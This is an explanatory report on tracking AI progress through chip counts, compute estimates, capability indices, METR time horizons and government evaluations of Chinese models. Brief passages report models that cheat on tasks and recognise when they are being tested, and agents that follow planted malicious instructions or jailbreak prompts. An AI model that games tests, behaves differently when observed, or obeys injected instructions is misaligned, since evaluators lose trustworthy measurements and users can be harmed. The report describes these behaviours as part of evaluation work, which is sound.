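Epoch AI made a much larger error with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 it estimated that there were 2.5 million of them, and said in the dataset that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon disclosed that there were just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI had extrapolated from its satellite-based estimates for two large Amazon sites by guessing their share of all Trainium2 chips. The bank Morgan Stanley had come much closer a year earlier, when it forecast 2025 production of 1.1 million from the packaging capacity that Amazon's manufacturer had set aside.

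Government rules sometimes make it possible to estimate how many chips a company has made. In January 2026, the United States capped exports of H200s to China at half of cumulative American sales, and Bloomberg reported that up to 1 million chips could be exported. Epoch AI took this as evidence that Nvidia had made about 2 million.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, at least half of them in that year. For individual chips, most of its 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

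The total has grown quickly since. Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of sales by manufacturer, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million across all the manufacturers it includes. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would have sold about 22 million more by the end of September 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. Google's chips fit that pace. Voronoi lists 976,000 H100-equivalents for them in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

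Not all of these chips are running. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, and the final customer then has to install the machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters for this, which leaves about 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

### Owners and users

Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't disclose how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides the sales among them using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the results against each company's spending. Using this method, it found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

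For anyone watching the frontier, ownership is the wrong measure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database counts it under the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of what five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers combined:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
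|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These estimates depend heavily on what the companies choose to reveal. OpenAI published its total power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted it into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. The memo is not neutral evidence, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was writing to its own investors. Google and Meta own their chips, but outsiders can only guess how many go to their AI laboratories rather than to advertising, recommendations or, in Google's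 case, cloud customers.

### What company accounts add

Hyperscalers report their capital spending every quarter but not how much of it goes to AI chips. Analysts can still use the figures to check estimates of chip purchases. They had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as Meta rapidly expanded its AI work. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. The same check works poorly for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses, and for Google, which buys many chips of its own design.

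Spending is also a poor guide to compute when companies buy different chips. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s, and a dollar spent on Trainium2 bought 4.4 times as much.

Cloud bills are more useful for developers that rent. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

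3,580,000,000 / (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. For OpenAI, Epoch AI could compare two methods. It estimated 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 from the cloud bill and 1.74 million from the power disclosure. The estimates for a year earlier were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Anthropic's figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Its reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, while the leaked memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain some of the difference.

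Contracts give the longest notice. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic announced a deal in 2026 for about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity starting in 2027. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's finance chief told investors about plans to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. Analysts with contacts in the supply chain may hear of deals earlier. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in early September 2025 that Anthropic would take at least 1 million TPUs, a month or so before Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. The firm was advertising its subscriptions when it made this claim, and the chips would arrive later than the order.

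None of these documents directly shows how much compute goes to research. A cloud bill, for example, covers experiments, training and customers' questions. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, but this estimate relies on reported company figures, and outsiders could not have derived the split from the total. Revenue helps somewhat, because a company with fast-growing sales must be using many of its chips for customers. But a model that only employees use brings in no revenue, so its costs would be hidden in the general research budget.

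### From chips to a possible training run

A chip count also gives a rough limit on the size of a training run. For 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed (their utilization):

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the result. Utilization of 30% or 50% instead of 40% would give about 4.6 or 7.7 × 10²⁶.

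The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Colossus 1 became the first single site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. An outsider doing this arithmetic would therefore have known about ten months before Grok 4's release in July 2025 that xAI could train a model on roughly that scale, but not whether it had started or whether the result would be any good.

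The result is an upper limit, and for the biggest developers it is now very high. All of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 20 times as many as Grok 4 needed. OpenAI could not have come near that without shutting down ChatGPT, because about half of its compute was serving customers. Epoch AI had also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of the total was left for final runs, or at most about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A chip count doesn't show whether a developer used that compute for one run of that size, five runs the size of Grok 4 or a thousand small experiments.

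### China

Export controls make China's chips the hardest to count. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese companies use a mix of legally bought, domestically made and smuggled chips, as well as chips rented abroad. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing abroad, according to a press report quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter about chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

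Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news investigations into chips that left legal supply chains. These cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 250,000 of which involve the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI adjusts this total down for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and up for undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, giving 700,000.

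The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates are a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected about as often.

Other estimates are lower but overlap. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates share a source. Zakaria built on a 2024 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used the same work for its gray-market calculation.

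Smuggled chips substantially raise China's share of the world's compute but don't change the world total, because Nvidia recorded them as ordinary sales to other buyers. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to the 1.16 million brings China to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI was using at the time. At the top of the estimated range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

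Chinese-made chips bring different problems. Cambricon, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small chips for other devices, leaving about 110,000 AI chips with the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. Huawei is far more important and publishes no such figure. Estimates for its Ascend chips in 2025 were about 805,000 from SemiAnalysis, 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, though the last may cover only chips made entirely within China.

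Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis and estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval is too narrow, since Bernstein's mix of older and newer chips would come to about 390,000, and the Commerce Department's number to little more than 150,000 even if every chip were the newer type. Epoch AI warns in the dataset not to take its ranges for Huawei's unit numbers too literally.

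Teardown firms buy Huawei chips, open them and study their layers and markings under a microscope to find out who made each part and with what process. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Findings like this help analysts judge how much of Huawei's output depends on foreign parts that export controls could cut off, but they don't show how many chips Huawei has made.

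It is also unclear which chips Chinese developers train on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face platform in May 2026. It found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that had disclosed training on Ascend chips. The press has widely reported that DeepSeek also trains on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its model documentation.

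### How well compute predicts ability

Chip counts would give useful warning of a jump in ability only if more compute reliably produced better models. It largely has when a single company keeps to its own methods. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems. But OpenAI had the results of the small runs and was comparing models it had built in the same way, advantages that outsiders lack.

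Across companies the relationship is much looser. For a model whose size and training data are public, a standard approximation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Meta's model on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute, so an analyst who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

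A company's rank in total compute is only a slightly better guide to its rank in capability. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic, and Meta about four-fifths as much. Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at using AI agents to write code, and that Meta was still trying to catch up. Having around a million H100-equivalents seems to be a fair sign that a company can compete at the frontier, but not that it will lead.

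The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift toward post-training and longer answers, which has probably weakened the link further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is much the same work as answering customers, so training and serving look even more alike from outside. When a model does better by working longer on each answer, its measured ability depends on how much compute its owner uses to run it as well as to train it.

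H100-equivalents are a poor measure of the capacity to run AI models, which depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data as well as on computing power. Using an index that includes these factors, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6 times.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. But Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models after early 2025, so outsiders cannot properly test whether training compute still predicts ability in the newest closed models, whose arrival they most want to foresee.

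## Measuring the pace of progress from tests of released models

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it instead of guessing at its ability from the developer's chips. No single benchmark works for long, so they need a common scale to combine scores from many tests into a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's far newer o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. In each case the benchmark can't show which model is stronger.

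### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item Response Theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) applies it to AI, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, in which each task has one parameter:

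p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

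A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best match the results. The models don't all need to be run on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks have some models in common. If models A and B were run on one benchmark, and B and C on another, an analyst can compare A with C through B.

CAISI stretches its scale so that 200 points triple the odds. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The gap is 460 points, so on any task GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of:

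3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task 12.5 / 13.5 ≈ 93% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger model succeeds about 58% of the time.

CAISI gives each score a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the true gap were 40 points narrower or wider, the 93% would become 91% or 94%, so statistical noise matters little. The choice of tasks matters more, because the method assumes that one number describes a model's ability. A model that is excellent at code but poor at interpreting images will score differently depending on how many tasks of each kind the tester includes. CAISI weights five fields equally, from cybersecurity to mathematics, which is reasonable, but other weightings could change the scores.

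### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the broadest public index, based on the work of Ho and colleagues. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For many benchmarks only the average score is available, so the index uses averages instead of answers to individual questions. It also gives each benchmark a slope, α:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model would need to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A sudden jump in ARC-AGI scores could therefore come from a modest gain in capability, which is one reason to distrust dramatic charts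 of a single benchmark.

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. On November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI, though that relationship may have changed since.

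Epoch AI now reports a 90% interval for each score and the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the ranking of models this close together is still uncertain.

Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the index, and two of the five authors work there. This is less concerning than it would be for a private evaluation, because the code is public.

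### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled humans take, so the measure has units that people can understand.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates instead. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

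p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is close to the one in Item Response Theory, except that it uses human time instead of estimated difficulty.

The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

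*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the measure, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, the point above which METR considered its task suite unreliable.

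Growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert reports growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but ErnestScribbler could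 not test for this bias.

A more serious objection is that equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming equal steps, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

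This could make progress seem to speed up as models pass through the easy stretch. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into a time horizon gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 46 minutes for o1 (late 2024), so models crossed the easy stretch at about the time growth in the horizon appeared to accelerate. The easy stretch is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, because the doubling time was even shorter in 2025, when the best models were past the 30-minute mark.

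Horizons are also a poor measure of ordinary work. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google report for AI use on their own projects. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as half a day of any employee's work. A change in how fast horizons grow could still be a useful warning, since AI research includes a lot of well-specified programming.

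### Which tests need the developers' help

Calculating most of the Epoch index requires only public access. Its scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud machines, which was possible because the model's weights are open.

METR publishes time horizons for public models, but it often has access to a model before the public does. It posted its figure for o3 on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so METR must have started before the release. It also needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview, which was never generally available.

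Without early access, results can take much longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR did not publish its figure until February 3, 2026. METR lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models with no measured horizon, and attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. An observer who relies on the chart could miss a fast-improving model because METR lacked the capacity to test it.

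### How long a change of pace takes to show

Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months and the doubling time suddenly falls to two. After t months, the horizon exceeds the old forecast by a factor of:

2^(t/2) / 2^(t/4) = 2^(t/4)

This is about 1.7 after three months, 2.8 after six and 8 after a year.

The error on one measurement can be larger than that. Cotra gives a central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. With errors that large, a measurement 1.7 times the forecast would not be surprising. The forecast would fall below the interval only when the measurement was about 2.3 times the forecast, which would take nearly five months. Even that assumes a new frontier model appears at the right moment and its central estimate is correct.

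Opus 4.6 is an example. An increase from five hours to 12 in two and a half months is a doubling about every two months. At the older pace of one doubling every four months, its horizon would have been about 7.7 hours, which is well inside the interval. The pace may have doubled by February 2026, but these two measurements could not establish that.

Testing more models helps measure the pace of progress, because random errors partly cancel out. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting acceleration. It fits two straight lines to the scores of frontier models, chooses the date where they meet, and raises an alarm if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise and every developer speeding up, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. When the noise increased from half to four times the normal level, detection took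 about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, which suggests that a speed-up at a single company would be harder to detect.

The detector's short delay comes with frequent false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. Suppose an official thinks, before looking at the data, that there is a 20% chance progress has sped up. Even if the detector never misses a real acceleration, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate further, which seems right.

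The simulation may also make an acceleration easier to detect than it would be in practice. Epoch AI acknowledges that the simulation has a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might build up gradually. A gradual acceleration would take longer to distinguish from noise.

### The accelerations announced so far

METR's March 2025 paper reported that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four, starting in 2024. The paper came out three to 14 months after the change would have begun, depending on the starting month. Later measurements of models from 2025 and 2026 made the evidence for the change much stronger.

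Epoch AI's method dates an acceleration in AI capability to April 2024, a result that Ho and colleagues published 20 months later, in December 2025. The rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times the earlier rate, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm. The delay shows how long a change of this size can go without a confirmed date, though it is not a fair test of the detector, which did not exist in 2024.

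The two groups were probably describing the same acceleration. The Epoch index does not use human task times, so its result is also evidence that the acceleration METR measured was more than a product of the easy stretch Fithian found. The likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Bogaart and colleagues date the faster trend to late 2024 in their November 2026 newsletter, so the starting date is still uncertain by about half a year.

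The change was also not obvious at the time. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores available at the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line only slightly underestimated the scores of the models that followed.

Progress may now be accelerating again. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Bogaart and colleagues noted that its score was above the trend for reasoning models, but cautioned that it was only one data point. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes them as continued exponential improvement on some abilities, with weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR's stronger evidence of a speed-up,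 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from internal data that Anthropic supplied.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. It can then no longer measure how good they are. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini looked nearly equal on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, scoring 96% and 93%. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 78% and 41%.

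Saturation is especially harmful when measuring pace because it hides gains by the most capable models. It also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so lopsided. METR had few very long tasks, so little in its data could rule out a horizon of 40 or 60 hours.

The usual response is to add harder tests, which the Epoch index makes fairly easy because it puts new benchmarks on the same scale as old ones. But a benchmark that every model fails is no more informative than one that every model passes, so a hard test becomes useful only once some models start to succeed. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

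METR's November update added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. A suite that can measure horizons four times as long lasts eight more months if horizons double every four months, but only four more if they double every two. An acceleration in progress, which the suite is supposed to detect, therefore also shortens the time it remains useful.

Hard tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. Open-ended tasks avoid a fixed ceiling but take up experts' time. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. This shows a limit of current models, but a score of zero gives no trend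 until some model does better.

### Training on test questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may remember the answers, a problem called contamination. Developers can also tune a model to a popular benchmark without copying its questions, and they can choose which results to publish.

Held-out benchmarks are the best defense against contamination. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. It also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones that supported a particular conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier on the tests its developer chose and about eight months behind on CAISI's. Part of this gap may come from contamination, and part may come from the developer choosing tests on which its model did well.

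Epoch AI's index is less protected from developers' influence because it includes scores they report. Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not the model does well. It warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

Constant inflation of test scores would have little effect on estimates of the pace of progress. If every model's score were 3 points too high, the slope would be the same. But inflation that grows over time would look just like an acceleration in progress. Comparing trends on private and public tests would help to tell the two apart, but private tests have much shorter histories.

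Benchmarks can change too. Epoch AI (2025) found that OSWorld, a popular test of how well models use a computer, was not stable over time, so two models tested on it a year apart may have been given slightly different versions.

### Weak elicitation

CAISI says its scores on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. It limits each model's budget on that benchmark to 500,000 tokens, weighted by type.

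Testing every model under the same conditions makes comparisons fairer, but it can hide progress if newer models gain more than older ones from a large token budget. METR instead adapts its approach to each model. It tries different tools and settings on a small practice set of tasks, then runs the main test and checks whether the model had enough tokens. This should get closer to a model's best performance, though some of the measured improvement may come from METR's better tools.

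Testers also have to catch cheating, in which a model gets the reward for a task without doing the work. METR searches for this automatically and has several people review suspicious runs. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognize when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use, and a larger budget or better tools would not fix that.

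Simple mistakes also matter. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, but lowered it to about 12 hours in March 2026 after finding an error in its statistical method. The correction was small compared with the confidence interval, but it equaled more than a month of progress at the recent pace.

### Release dates and when a model gained its abilities

Trend charts date models by their release, so a real acceleration can look like steady progress if developers start holding models back for longer. No statistical method can fix this from public scores alone, because developers rarely say when training finished. When they do, observers can correct the chart. METR posted its time horizon for Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version.

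With a similar delay, outsiders would notice a fall in the doubling time from four months to two about seven months after it began inside the company. The fall would need nearly five of those months to stand out from the error on one measurement. By the time outsiders noticed, the horizon of the company's best internal model would be more than ten times as long as when the change began.

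## How government institutes test models whose makers do not cooperate

CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with UK AISI. Most estimate a capability lag, which is how many months after the leading models another model reaches the same measured level.

### From download to score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. It covers an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai). CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers that it controlled. Had it used Z.ai's online service, the developer could have seen the questions or changed the model between tests, but customers of that service may get somewhat different results from CAISI's.

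CAISI first checks that it is running a model properly, because a badly configured model scores badly. For GLM-5.2, it used the settings Z.ai recommends and a compressed version of the weights, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on a set of graduate-level science questions and a 2026 mathematics competition. On CAISI's own mathematics tests, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplies lowered GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%.

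Matching the developer's scores is good evidence that the model is working. It is weaker evidence that the model is working in tests where it acts as an agent, using tools over hundreds of steps, because both reproduced tests consist of short-answer questions.

CAISI then adds tests that the developer did not choose. Some are held-out benchmarks, such as PortBench. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also used the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

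For most agent tests, CAISI gives every model the same basic software and the same budget of weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new material, but processes 10 million input tokens in all because it keeps rereading its own history. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 592,000 tokens, which is within PortBench's limit of 1 million but over SWE-Bench Verified's limit of 500,000.

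The American half of the comparison does depend on developer cooperation. CAISI tested non-public versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. An outsider with only the public versions would have recorded more refusals on cyber tasks and would probably have underestimated the lag.

### Five evaluations in ten months

CAISI's first evaluation, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap between the American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

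The evaluation also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The second evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the same as V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5%. But on one mathematics test it scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%, so that test alone would have shown no lag.

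The figure of about eight months comes from CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, from August 2025. V4 Pro's scores appear below with those of GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested two months later, and the American model GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 70.5% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 39.3% |
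| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 40.7% | not reported | 21.4% |
| PortBench | Software | 78.0% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81.0% | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | not reported |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79.0% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 95.5% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100.0% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96.4% | 96.4% | 95.5% |
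| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 98.7% | 95.7% | 97.8% |

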